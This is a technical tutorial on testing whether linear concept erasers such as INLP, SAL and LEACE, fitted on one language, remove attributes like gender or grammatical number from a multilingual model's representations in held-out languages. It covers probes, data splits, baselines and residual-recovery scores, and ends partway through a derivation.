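# Measuring how much of an erased attribute can still be read in languages left out of the erasure

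## Erasers, probes and held-out languages: the background

Concept erasure removes a chosen piece of information, such as a person's gender, from the vectors that a language model computes as it reads a text. Erasure methods use labelled examples, usually from one language, to learn what to remove. For example, a developer with a multilingual model can use English biographies, labelled by their subjects' gender, to fit a transformation after which a simple classifier can no longer tell the biographies of women from those of men. The developer can then apply the same transformation to French biographies and test whether a classifier can still read gender from them. Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) ran this experiment with English, French and Spanish in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, and found that a classifier could still read gender in languages not used to fit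 the transformation.

The transformation is an eraser, and gender is the attribute. English is the source language because the eraser was fitted on labelled English data. No French data was used in the fit, so French is a held-out language.

### Representations and probes

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called its representation. To get one vector for a whole biography, Gonen and colleagues averaged the last-layer vectors of all its tokens. Their model was multilingual BERT (mBERT), a 110-million-parameter network that Google trained on text in about a hundred languages. It uses the same weights for every language, so the vectors for English and French biographies are in the same space, and researchers can apply a map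 fitted on one language to the other.

Languages that share a common space may still use it differently. Some of the content appears to be shared. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that, for the same grammatical concept, up to half of the features (components of the model's internal activity) coincide between languages with very different structures, and that one feature is among the most influential in all 15 of the studied languages that inflect for gender. But the language of a text also strongly affects its vector. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, plotted the vectors of German and French summaries of the same Swiss court cases and found that the direction of greatest variation separated the two languages almost exactly.

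Researchers usually examine what a representation contains with a probe, a classifier trained to predict an attribute from representations while the model stays unchanged. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, w·x + b, and decides by comparing such sums, so its decision boundaries are flat.

A probe's accuracy means little without a floor, the score of a predictor that ignores the representation. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT, the English-language relative of mBERT. Their probes scored 93.5% on named entities (people, places, organisations) and 85.1% on the beginnings of phrases. Always guessing the most common label scores 86.1% on named entities and 59.3% on phrase beginnings, so the probes beat their floors by 7.4 and 25.8 points respectively.

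### Decodable and used

A probe that beats its floor shows that the attribute is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it. To test whether the model also relies on that information, Elazar and colleagues erased each property from BERT's last layer and checked how well the model still predicted words. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas removing an equal number of random directions left it at 89.7%. Erasing phrase beginnings, which the probe had found easily, left accuracy almost unchanged (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much erasure hurt word prediction. Six is a small number for a correlation. The phrase-beginning result is better evidence, because one clear case of decodable information that the model doesn't use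 is enough to show that decodability doesn't imply use.

There are multilingual instances too. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, studied models that match captions to images and do much worse in languages such as Swahili than in English. A linear probe told which of 13 languages a caption was in with more than 99% accuracy, so a natural suspicion was that this language signal crowded out the content. They erased it. The probe fell to chance, and success at finding the right caption for an image moved by at most 1.5 percentage points, about as much as after removing random directions. (They could not settle whether a nonlinear language signal plays a part.)

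Even when a model uses an attribute, a probe may read it from features that have little effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model. Disabling the features that both the probe and the model's behaviour depended on flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Disabling the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and disabling random features flipped 1%.

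If a probe recovers gender from French vectors after an erasure fitted on English, anyone who trains a classifier on those vectors can recover the gender of the people described. This does not establish that the model treats French-speaking women and men differently, which would require measuring its behaviour.

### Three linear erasers

An eraser is a map fitted once on labelled data and then applied unchanged to every representation. The three methods below all have the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b is a constant vector, and they differ in how they find P.

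*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced **INLP**, or iterative nullspace projection. INLP first trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute. The classifier's output depends only on a vector's components along its weights, which define one direction, or a few if the attribute has more than two values. INLP removes those components by projecting all the vectors onto the nullspace, the part of the space at right angles to the weights, where the classifier's output no longer varies. One round is seldom enough, because several directions may each carry part of the attribute. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the projected vectors and projects again, repeating until no new classifier does better than guessing the majority class. Together, these steps amount to a single projection onto the intersection of all the classifiers' nullspaces.

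The procedure is simple but can be very destructive. To remove the grammatical relations between words from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12%, so the drop is weak evidence about the role of grammar.

**SAL**, or spectral attribute removal, works without classifiers. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) start from the cross-covariance matrix of representation and label, whose entry in row i and column j measures how coordinate i of the representation varies with label j. They then apply singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, to find perpendicular directions in the representation space, sorted by how strongly each covaries with the label. SAL drops the first k directions. k can't exceed the rank of the matrix,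 and within that limit they choose the smallest k for which the largest singular value exceeds the largest remaining one by a set factor. On GloVe, an older set of English word vectors, dropping two directions reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50.2%. INLP had needed 35 rounds on similar data to reach 49.3%.

**LEACE**, short for least-squares concept erasure, answers the question that SAL leaves open, namely which of the many maps that remove the covariance does the least harm. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the answer as a formula, with no search and no training loop:

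r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − μ)

- x is the representation to be edited, a vector of d numbers, and r(x) is the edited version.
- μ is the mean of all representations in the fitting data.
- W is the whitening matrix, the (pseudo)inverse square root of the covariance matrix of the representations. Multiplying by W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions.
- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, and undoes the rescaling.
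- C, which enters through Q, is the cross-covariance matrix of representation and label, with d rows and one column for each class.
- Q is the orthogonal projection onto the space that the columns of WC span, which is the part of the whitened space that correlates with the label. Written out, Q = (WC)(WC)⁺.

Read from right to left, the formula centres the vector, whitens it, keeps only the part that correlates with the attribute, returns that part to the original scale, and subtracts it from x. Of all maps Px + b that bring the covariance with the label to zero, this one changes the representations least, measured by mean squared distance. LEACE preserves more of the original data than SAL and INLP, which use orthogonal projections, because its projection is generally oblique and accounts for correlations between the removed directions and the rest.

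To erase the 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, Belrose and colleagues removed only 17 dimensions with LEACE. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a classifier still beat the majority guess. The choice of eraser also affects how much a model appears to use the erased attribute. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Because both methods remove the same linear information, Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to the damage SAL does to other information.

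### Linear guardedness

These methods aim to make a set of representations linearly guard an attribute, which means that no linear predictor of the attribute achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues require this to hold for every convex loss function, including the cross-entropy loss ordinarily used to train classifiers.

They proved that the condition holds if and only if all classes have the same mean representation. A linear predictor's average output over the women's biographies equals its output at their mean representation, and likewise for men. With a convex loss, replacing each biography's representation with its class mean therefore cannot raise the predictor's expected loss. If the class means are equal, this replacement gives every biography the same representation, so no predictor can do better than a constant. Conversely, they showed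 that if two class means differ, some small nonzero weighting of the coordinates achieves a lower cross-entropy loss than the best constant.

The class means are equal exactly when the representation and the label have zero covariance. The covariance of coordinate i with the indicator of class j is the probability of class j multiplied by the gap between that class's mean and the overall mean on coordinate i, so the covariance is zero exactly when the gap is zero. This is why SAL also reaches linear guardedness when k is set to the full rank of the cross-covariance matrix.

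Linear guardedness is defined in terms of loss, but experimenters mostly report accuracy, which can be above chance even when an attribute is linearly guarded. Suppose the representation is a single number, with the values −1, −1 and 2 for three women and 1, 1 and −2 for three men. Both groups have a mean of zero, so the attribute is linearly guarded, but the rule "positive means man" classifies four of the six correctly. A logistic-regression probe fitted to the optimum on these data would give the number zero weight. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC, another common score, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases.

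### Where the guarantee stops

Linear guardedness applies only to linear predictors, and a small neural network can often still recover what a linear eraser has hidden. Even a linear classifier trained for some other task may reveal the attribute. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the decisions of a two-way classifier cannot leak a guarded binary attribute, and shows how those of a classifier with more classes can. For example, suppose four clusters of points lie one in each quadrant of a plane, with women in two opposite quadrants and men in the other two, and the two groups have the same mean. Gender is then linearly guarded. A four-way classifier that predicts the quadrant still reveals gender, although it is linear up to its last step, the choice of the highest-scoring class.

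The guarantee is also limited to the sample used to estimate the eraser's matrices. The class means are exactly equal on that sample but, as He and colleagues note, not necessarily on new data from the same source. The guarantee may also fail within subgroups. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues warned in the INLP paper that gender may be guarded across a whole set of biographies but still readable among those of nurses. He and colleagues found this problem in chest X-rays. After LEACE had removed the sign of a chest tube from the image vectors overall, a classifier could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis.

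The data used to fit the eraser contain nothing from a held-out language, so the eraser works there only under a strict condition. Let d_en and d_fr be the differences between the mean vectors of women's and men's biographies in English and French. The eraser multiplies every vector by P and adds a constant that is the same for both genders, so the French difference after erasure is P·d_fr. For an attribute with two values, LEACE removes one direction, and P sends only multiples of d_en to zero (assuming that the English data vary in every direction). French is therefore linearly guarded only if d_fr lies along exactly the same line as d_en. With a plain orthogonal projection, an angle of 30 degrees between the two leaves half the length of the French difference in place. How well a new probe can detect the remaining difference depends on how widely French vectors scatter along it, and even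 a small difference is enough if they scatter little.

The angle between the English and French directions affects a classifier less than an eraser. At the same angle, a classifier that uses the English direction would still capture 87% of the French difference, and might sort French biographies very well. A probe trained on English can therefore work in another language, suggesting that the attribute is shared, even when the attribute survives an English eraser there.

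The theory doesn't establish whether an eraser will work in a new language, so this has to be measured. Evidence from a related problem suggests partial success. In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to remove language identity, fitting it on sentences from 12 languages. In plots of the erased vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, sentences from those 12 were thoroughly mixed, while sentences from six other languages remained somewhat clustered by language. The clustering therefore remained in the languages that LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover, although a plot is weaker evidence than a probe and the attribute was not gender or number.

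An eraser can also behave well on new data in the sense that it does not damage the vectors. Fan and colleagues fitted LEACE to remove source or language from text vectors, applied it to unseen benchmarks, and saw no loss of quality there. The benchmarks did not test whether LEACE removed source or language from the new vectors.

### Who needs the measurement

Gonen and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting to know whether erasure carries over, and they correspond to two groups of people.

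The first group wants to remove sensitive attributes from systems that serve speakers of many languages, but has labels mainly in English. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that most fairness datasets cover only English. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same imbalance in fairness studies to the difficulty of collecting demographic labels on a large scale. Another survey, *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), found that research on multilingual models often evaluates bias but rarely tries to reduce it, and called for checks on whether English debiasing methods work in other languages. One reason to doubt that they do is that Spanish and French mark gender on nouns and adjectives throughout a text, while English largely confines it to pronouns and names. The English data used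 to fit an eraser may therefore lack many of the cues that reveal gender in French.

These users need to know what someone could still extract from the vectors of a language that the users could not label. Debiasing studies more often report a fairness gap, as Shao and colleagues do in their 2025 paper. Such a gap might be, for instance, how much more reliably a classifier recognises men's professions than women's. It depends on how one downstream classifier uses the vectors, so it can shrink while the attribute stays readable.

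The second group of researchers asks whether a multilingual model encodes a grammatical or social category once for all languages or separately for each. Overlapping features and transferable classifiers show that languages share some of the encoding, but not how much is separate. Erasure is a stricter test. If removing the English direction for grammatical number reduces every new linear probe in Turkish to its floor, Turkish had no linear encoding of number beyond the English one. If the probes still recover number, some of the encoding is specific to Turkish, or at least absent from English.

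Related work intervenes on such directions and observes how the model's behavior changes. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers fifteen languages and four models, and concludes that the models share mechanisms across languages for subject–verb number agreement, for the gender of pronouns, and for questions and relative clauses that move an object out of its usual place. This is evidence about which mechanisms the models use, but a model may well use one mechanism for agreement in two languages and still carry, in one of them, other traces of number that a probe can find.

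## Setting up the test: attribute, languages, data splits and baselines

The experiment with English and French biographies works for any attribute and any set of languages. A complete run has six steps:

1. Choose an attribute, the languages, a layer of the model, and a rule for turning token vectors into one vector per item.
2. Split the labelled data into separate parts for fitting erasers, training probes, choosing among probes, and testing.
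3. Fit an eraser on the source language.
4. Apply it, unchanged, to the representations of every held-out language.
5. Train a new recovery probe on the erased representations of each held-out language, and score it on that language's test part.
6. Repeat with the next source language, and enter the scores in a table of source languages by test languages.

Steps 3 to 5 take a few lines of code, but the choices around them need more care. A poor label or a careless split can create apparent recovery or hide real recovery, regardless of what the eraser did.

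### An attribute with one meaning

If a label means different things in two languages, a high recovery score may only show that the eraser removed something else. Gender is the usual example, because a person's gender is easily confused with grammatical gender, the class to which a language assigns a noun. For objects, this assignment is mostly arbitrary. Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* that "spoon" is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish. Turkish has no grammatical gender and uses one pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it".

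Suppose a researcher fits an eraser on English sentences about men and women, then probes Spanish nouns for grammatical gender. The probe will probably succeed because the English data contained nothing about the grammatical gender of nouns like "spoon", so its success would not count against the eraser.

The two kinds of gender also mix within a text about one person. French possessives agree with the thing possessed, so a man's biography may contain the feminine possessive in *sa carrière* ("his career"), while the adjectives that describe him are masculine. Only some of the endings in the text therefore reveal his gender. A test of a person's gender should label the person and treat the endings as one cue among several.

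Grammatical number can also be hard to label, though it looks safer. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, counted how often verbs agree with their subjects in annotated text. When a plural subject noun comes before its verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% of the time in Turkish, where marking the plural on the verb is optional. Labels taken from the verb would therefore mark most of these Turkish clauses as singular. Taking the label from the noun avoids this problem. Languages with a dual, a separate form for two, also need a rule, such as leaving the dual forms out.

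### Languages, layer and pooling

A "held-out" language is one left out of the eraser's data, though the model may have seen it in training. Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021) used the word similarly in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*. They trained linear probes for grammatical features on seven languages and applied them to six others, all of which were in mBERT's pretraining data. They did not study erasure. If a model was trained on very little text in a language, its vectors for that language may barely encode the attribute, leaving little to erase. A useful set of languages includes close relatives of the source language, unrelated languages, and more than one script.

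The choice of layer matters because models don't encode an attribute equally well in every layer. Shapiro and colleagues probed every second layer of mBERT and found grammatical features easiest to recover at layer 6 of 12 in all seven languages, with scores declining towards the top. Gonen and colleagues used the last layer for gender. Researchers should choose the layer using source-language data before they look at any held-out score, or report several layers. Otherwise they could choose the layer with the most striking leakage.

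Pooling is the rule that combines token vectors. Where mBERT had split a word into pieces, Shapiro and colleagues added up the vectors of the pieces. Averaging gave similar scores but a smaller gap between the real task and a control task with random labels. But a summed vector tends to get longer as the number of pieces grows, and a plural ending often adds a piece, so a probe might detect grammatical number partly from the vector's length. For whole texts, averaging over all tokens is the simple choice. The pooling rule has to be the same in every language and in both fitting and testing, because an eraser fitted on averaged vectors is not guaranteed to remove the attribute from single-token vectors.

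The same rule applies to centring and scaling. If a researcher centres the French vectors on the French mean, the procedure has used French data, even if those data are unlabelled.

### The results table

Gonen and colleagues' published results for gender in mBERT show the layout. Each of the last three columns is for an INLP eraser fitted on one language, and each row is for the language in which they trained and tested a new linear probe. The entries are accuracies in percent, and the floor is the share of the majority class.

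| Test language | Floor | Before erasure | English eraser | French eraser | Spanish eraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.7 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| French | 71.5 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 71.4 | 94.9 |
| Spanish | 72.6 | 85.7 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 72.5 |

The diagonal cells, where the source and test languages are the same, show whether the eraser works at all. The other six cells measure recovery in held-out languages. Each column shows in which languages the attribute can still be read after applying one eraser, and each row shows which source language's eraser removes the most of the attribute in a given test language. Erasers fitted on several languages have their own columns, where a cell counts as held-out only if the test language is not among the sources.

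Researchers who study unlearning, which changes a model's weights so that it forgets particular facts, use the same design. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes unlearning in one language and testing in all the others, and unlearning in several languages and testing in one left out. It also uses transliteration to test the effect of script in Hindi and Chinese. The scores measure how much the model forgets, so they do not show whether a probe could recover an attribute.

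### Data roles

The data split in He et al. is a good one to follow, though their vectors came from images. In each of five rounds, they set aside a test portion, then gave 80% of the remainder to the eraser and 20% to the recovery probes. They held back a tenth of each share for model selection. The eraser and the probes therefore never share data, and nothing from the test portion enters training or selection. Without this separation, the test can be uninformative. On the data used to fit LEACE, an optimally fitted logistic-regression probe gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, regardless of how well the attribute can be recovered from new data.

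In a cross-lingual test, the data for fitting the eraser come from the source language, and the data for training, selecting and testing the probe come from the held-out language. Only the diagonal cells need all four parts from one language. The parts can still overlap through translation, because some corpora contain the same sentences in many languages. An English sentence may be in the fitting data while its French translation is in the test set. The eraser equalises the class means on the English sample, including any chance differences between the classes, such as the plural sentences being more often about politics. The French translations share some of those differences, so the attribute may look better erased from them than it would from new French sentences.

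Translations can also inflate a probe's score. A probe trained on several languages at once may memorise that a certain German sentence is plural and then recognise its French translation. Keeping each sentence and all its translations in the same split prevents both errors.

The same rule applies to anything else items share, such as an author or a patient. *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech Recognition* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020) randomly splits a corpus whose Polish part has 10,919 tweets by only 86 users, about 127 each. A probe trained on such a split can learn to recognise individual authors by their topics and phrasing, and assign each the right gender. It would then score well on the test tweets even if it could not tell the gender of new authors.

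Sample sizes should match across languages. Otherwise, one source language could look better than another merely because its eraser was fitted on more examples. Gonen et al. had 255,682 English biographies and 42,773 French ones, a ratio of about six to one. He et al. derive that, when the attribute has a strong signal, the squared difference between class means that LEACE leaves on new data from the same source is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of fitting examples. In that case, fitting on six times the data leaves about a sixth of the squared difference.

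Training sets have to match across languages in the number of labelled items, not sentences. Shapiro and colleagues cut every training set to 800 sentences, which still left 24,345 tokens in Spanish and 8,244 in Turkish. Turkish also had the lowest scores, and they warned that this might be related to its smaller token count. The safest course is to draw the same number of items, in the same class proportions, for every language, and to repeat the analysis with all the data to see how the reduction affected the results.

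### The available datasets

Five resources could supply the labels, though none was made for this test. Three concern people: Multilingual BiasBios (Zhao and colleagues), the Twitter corpus, and MSEFair (Shao and colleagues), a set of posts from question-and-answer sites for programmers. The other two concern grammar. Universal Dependencies is a large collection of sentences in which linguists have annotated every word, and Jumelet and colleagues derived MultiBLiMP from it.

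| Dataset | Attribute and origin of the label | Coverage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BiasBios | Person's gender, from pronouns | Biographies: 397,907 English, 82,863 Spanish, 59,490 French, 12,976 German | Four European languages, three of them with far more men |
| Twitter hate-speech corpus | Author's gender, race and age, from profile photos; country, from profile location | Tweets: 83,077 English, 10,919 Polish, 5,671 Italian, 4,831 Spanish, 1,852 Portuguese | Noisy labels, few authors in some languages |
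| MSEFair | Author's reputation, from the site's records | Posts: 20,292 English, 11,856 Russian, 8,352 Portuguese | Reputation depends on the quality of posts |
| MultiBLiMP 1.0 | Number, person and gender in agreement, from annotation | 128,321 sentence pairs in 101 languages | At most 100 pairs per condition |
| Universal Dependencies 2.15 | Grammatical features of words, from annotation | 296 annotated corpora in 168 languages | Very uneven sizes |

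BiasBios fits the test best because its label describes a person and has the same definition in each language. Zhao and colleagues collected the texts separately for each language from web pages, so translations should be rare, though a well-known person may have a biography in two languages. A weakness is that the pronoun used to assign the label usually appears in the text. Zhao and colleagues also made a "scrubbed" version without names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr." Scrubbing probably removes more of the evidence in English than in Spanish, where gendered endings remain. Obtaining enough texts is also difficult, because Gonen and colleagues had to collect them again with the published scripts and found too few in German to use.

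In the Twitter corpus, face-analysis software estimated users' gender, race and age from their profile photos. These labels have the advantage of not depending on the wording of the tweets, but they contain errors. When Huang and colleagues compared them with human judgements for 50 users per language, the software was 94.4% accurate on gender, 88.4% on race and 82.8% on age.

Two of the four attributes also change meaning between languages. The corpus divides users by age at the median, which is 43 in the Italian data and 26 in the Portuguese, so a 35-year-old may be "young" in Italian and "old" in Portuguese. The country label separates Americans from everyone else in English, and Brazilians from everyone else in Portuguese, so an English eraser for "country" shouldn't be expected to remove the difference between Brazil and Portugal. Of the four attributes, gender keeps its meaning best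 across languages.

The MSEFair label comes from the sites' own reputation records, and Shao and colleagues compare users in the top 1% with those in the bottom 98%. Votes on posts are a major source of reputation, so any vector that encodes how good a post is will also help to predict its writer's reputation group. The Russian data add a second alphabet. Shao and colleagues' published results on MSEFair, BiasBios and the Twitter corpus are fairness gaps, so the recovery test has largely not been run on these data, apart from the BiasBios experiment by Gonen and colleagues.

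The grammatical resources cover far more languages. MultiBLiMP covers subject–verb number agreement in 90 languages, using pairs such as "the boys walk" and "the boys walks" to test whether a model assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. For erasure, a researcher would keep the correct sentence and label its subject. One sentence can yield several pairs, which must then stay in the same data split. MultiBLiMP is limited to 100 pairs per condition (plural subjects before the verb, for instance), which makes it too small to fit an eraser in 768 dimensions. It is better suited to testing an eraser that has been fitted on Universal Dependencies.

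Universal Dependencies has little data for some languages. The corpora that Shapiro and colleagues used for Marathi and Tagalog had 376 and 292 tokens. The "gender" feature in Universal Dependencies also needs care, because it applies to pronouns in English but mainly to nouns, adjectives and articles in Spanish.

### Reference values for each cell

A score after erasure means little alone. Each cell needs five other numbers for comparison.

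The score before erasure shows how much there was to remove. In the table above, the score for gender starts at 85.7% in Spanish, far below English, possibly because Spanish often omits subject pronouns, which would weaken both the cues and the labels.

Researchers should compute the floor as the accuracy on the test items of always guessing the most common label in the training data. In the Portuguese tweets that Shao and colleagues used, 682 of 816 training tweets belong to one gender, but only 60 of 163 test tweets do. Always guessing that gender would be right for 37% of the test tweets.

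An eraser fitted on the test language shows what erasure achieves when labels are available in that language. It should bring a new linear probe down to about the floor. If it doesn't, the sample size or the code is at fault, and the results for held-out languages can't be interpreted. A nonlinear probe will often stay above the floor even when the linear probe reaches it. Suppose the test language is French, and a nonlinear probe scores 70% after an eraser fitted on French and 80% after one fitted on English. Only the 10-point difference is due to the change of language.

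A random projection that removes the same number of dimensions shows whether the drop in score depends on which directions are removed.

An eraser fitted on shuffled labels should leave recovery almost unchanged, since it has learned only noise. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score at the floor, and a higher score suggests that the training and test sets share items. Shapiro and colleagues used a stricter control for attributes of words. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random set of labels, with realistic frequencies, and kept that set the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising words. Their probes scored much higher on the real task in all seven languages. The gap was smallest in Afrikaans, and narrower at the lower layers than at the higher ones.

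### Residual recovery

Residual recovery combines three of these numbers:

residual recovery = (score after erasure − floor) / (score before erasure − floor)

Suppose a probe scores 90% before erasure and 80% after it, with a floor of 50%. The residual recovery is (80 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.75, so the probe keeps three quarters of its advantage over guessing. A value of 0 means that the probe does no better than the floor, and 1 means that erasure did not change its score. He et al. use a ratio of the same form, with AUROC as the score and 0.5 as the floor.

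Residual recovery depends heavily on the floor. After the English eraser is applied, gender in Spanish has a residual recovery of (82.8 − 72.6) / (85.7 − 72.6), or 78%, with a floor of 72.6%. A floor of 50%, which would be wrong for these data, would give 92%.

The ratio also depends on the score used. If a probe's outputs for women and men follow two bell curves of equal width, and half the people are women, accuracies of 90% and 80% correspond to AUROCs of 0.965 and 0.883. Residual recovery for the same erasure is then 75% by accuracy and 82% by AUROC. Neither is the true percentage of "gender information" left, so comparisons between cells should use the same score.

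Residual recovery becomes unstable when the score before erasure is close to the floor, because the denominator is small. If a probe beats the floor by only 5 points before erasure, a 1-point error in the score after erasure shifts residual recovery by 20 percentage points. It is better to leave such a cell blank and say that the attribute was hardly readable in that language before erasure.

### Skewed classes and sampling error

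When one class is much larger than the other, accuracy can fail to show that an attribute is still readable. Suppose 80% of the biographies are of men, and a probe's scores for women and men follow bell curves half a standard deviation apart, with women scoring higher on average. The most accurate rule labels a person a woman only when the score is very high, which hardly ever happens, so its accuracy is 80.0%, the same as always guessing "man". But a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man 64% of the time. This probability is the AUROC, and its chance level is 0.5 whatever the class sizes.

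Balanced accuracy also solves the problem. It is the average of the accuracy on women and the accuracy on men, so a constant guess always gets 50% (in general, one divided by the number of classes). With a threshold halfway between the curves, the probe in this example gets 60%. Training should also give the two classes equal weight, or the probe will learn to favour the larger one.

Gender imbalance in the data affects how much the published diagonal cells can show. In BiasBios, Zhao and colleagues counted 1.2 men for each woman in English, 2.5 in French, 2.7 in Spanish and 3.5 in German. An accuracy equal to the majority share is therefore good evidence of linear erasure in English but weaker evidence in French and Spanish, where a faint trace of gender might not change any predictions.

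Sampling error also matters near the floor. A score p on n independent test items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 55% on 2,000 balanced items, this is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points, so 55% is more than four standard errors above 50%. On the 163 Portuguese test tweets, the standard error would be 3.9 points, and 55% could easily be chance. Sampling error is even larger for small classes. The Italian test tweets include only five in the smaller race category, and Shao and colleagues left that cell out.

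The formula assumes that the items are independent. Tweets by the same user are not, and neither are translations of the same sentence, so the standard error should be estimated by resampling whole users, or whole sentences with their translations. A large table will also contain some false positives, since among 60 cells with no real recovery, we would expect one or two to exceed the floor by two standard errors by chance.

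### Where in the model to probe

Where to probe depends on how the eraser is used. If a developer erases stored vectors and passes them on, the test should use those vectors, since they are all anyone can examine. If the developer erases at one layer while the model is running, later layers keep computing with the edited vectors, and the attribute may become linearly readable again a few layers later. Two 2026 studies show this, but neither involved language or a held-out domain.

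In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained DINOv2, an image model from Meta, to tell landbirds from waterbirds in pictures whose background, land or water, always matched the bird. They then used LEACE to remove information about the background at block 9. A new linear probe at that block detected the background with an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

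Their explanation is that LEACE equalises the class means but leaves the classes with different patterns of spread, which later layers can turn into a difference in means. For example, suppose a number is −1 or 1 for land pictures, and −3 or 3 for water pictures, equally often. Both classes have a mean of zero, so a linear probe finds nothing. The ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Applying it to the number and to its negative and adding the results gives the absolute value, which is 1 for land and 3 for water, so a linear probe can now separate the classes perfectly. All of DINOv2 was still being trained with the eraser in place, and Fel and colleagues argue that training can strengthen this kind of encoding. A model with fixed weights might show less of it.

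An attribute can return without training, however. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of their model, AION-1, fixed. The attribute they erased was how far a galaxy's light spreads out. Because this is a quantity, not a class, they scored probes by R², the share of its variance that the probe predicts. A rank-one LEACE eraser, applied after the first of 12 blocks, reduced R² from 0.903 to 0. After the attention step of the second block, R² was back to 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

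The zero applied to the average over all of a galaxy's tokens. Individual tokens may have kept the information, and attention, which moves information between tokens, could then have restored it to the average. Zhang and colleagues stress that many parts of the first block encode the attribute. The erasure still lowered the R² of a probe for the galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance, by 0.054 at the end of the model, compared with 0.011 for an eraser fitted on shuffled labels. The version of the attribute that returned therefore did not fully replace what the eraser had removed.

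In a multilingual model, a high score at a later layer could mean that the attribute has become readable again after erasure or that the languages match poorly. An eraser fitted on the test language helps separate these explanations. If a Turkish eraser removes number at layer 6 but number is fully readable in Turkish again at layer 8, then high recovery at layer 8 after an English eraser is not evidence of a difference between English and Turkish. The comparison has to be made at layer 6.

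## Choosing the probes that try to recover the attribute

Each score in the results table depends on the probe as well as the eraser. A researcher can apply a frozen probe, trained before the erasure, or train a recovery probe on the erased vectors. The two can give completely different scores, because an edit can make a frozen probe fail without removing any information.

Suppose singular nouns have the value 1 along some direction, plural nouns have the value 3, and a probe separates them at 2. An edit subtracts 2 from every value. The frozen probe, whose threshold is still 2, now labels every noun singular and scores 50% on balanced data. A new probe trained on the edited values separates them at 0 and scores 100%.

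### A study with a frozen probe

Choenni and Shutova (2020), in *Cross-neutralising*, used an edit of this kind to ask whether multilingual models encode the grammar of different languages jointly. They took 25 features from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database that records properties such as whether a language puts a possessor before or after the noun. They studied mBERT and XLM-R, a comparable model covering 100 languages. For each of 14 languages, they collected 10,000 sentences and labelled every sentence with the language's value for the feature. They grouped the languages into seven pairs, such as Portuguese and Spanish or Hindi and Marathi. They then trained a probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, on the first language of each pair and tested it on the second.

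They then computed the mean vector of one language, such as Spanish, subtracted it from the vectors of the other languages, and applied the same probe again. If the models encode each language's grammar separately, the probe's accuracy on the other languages should not change. If they encode it jointly, accuracy should fall in languages that share the Spanish value and stay the same in the rest.

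The results for mBERT mostly fit joint encoding. For the order of possessor and noun, subtracting the Spanish mean cut accuracy by 50 percentage points on average in languages that share the Spanish order, and changed it by 1 point in the rest. Subtracting the Marathi mean cut accuracy by 84 points in languages with the Marathi order and did not change it in the others. The results for XLM-R were similar.

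One exception was the feature for how a language forms yes–no questions. Subtracting the Spanish mean raised accuracy by 26 points in languages with the same value as Spanish and lowered it by 14 points in the others. The probe had misclassified Spanish from the start as a language that uses a question particle, and the languages that lost accuracy were those that do use one.

This is good evidence that the probe relies on directions that several languages share. It is not evidence that the subtraction removed anything. The edit subtracts the same vector u from every sentence, and for a linear probe with weights w and bias b,

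w·(x − u) + (b + w·u) = w·x + b

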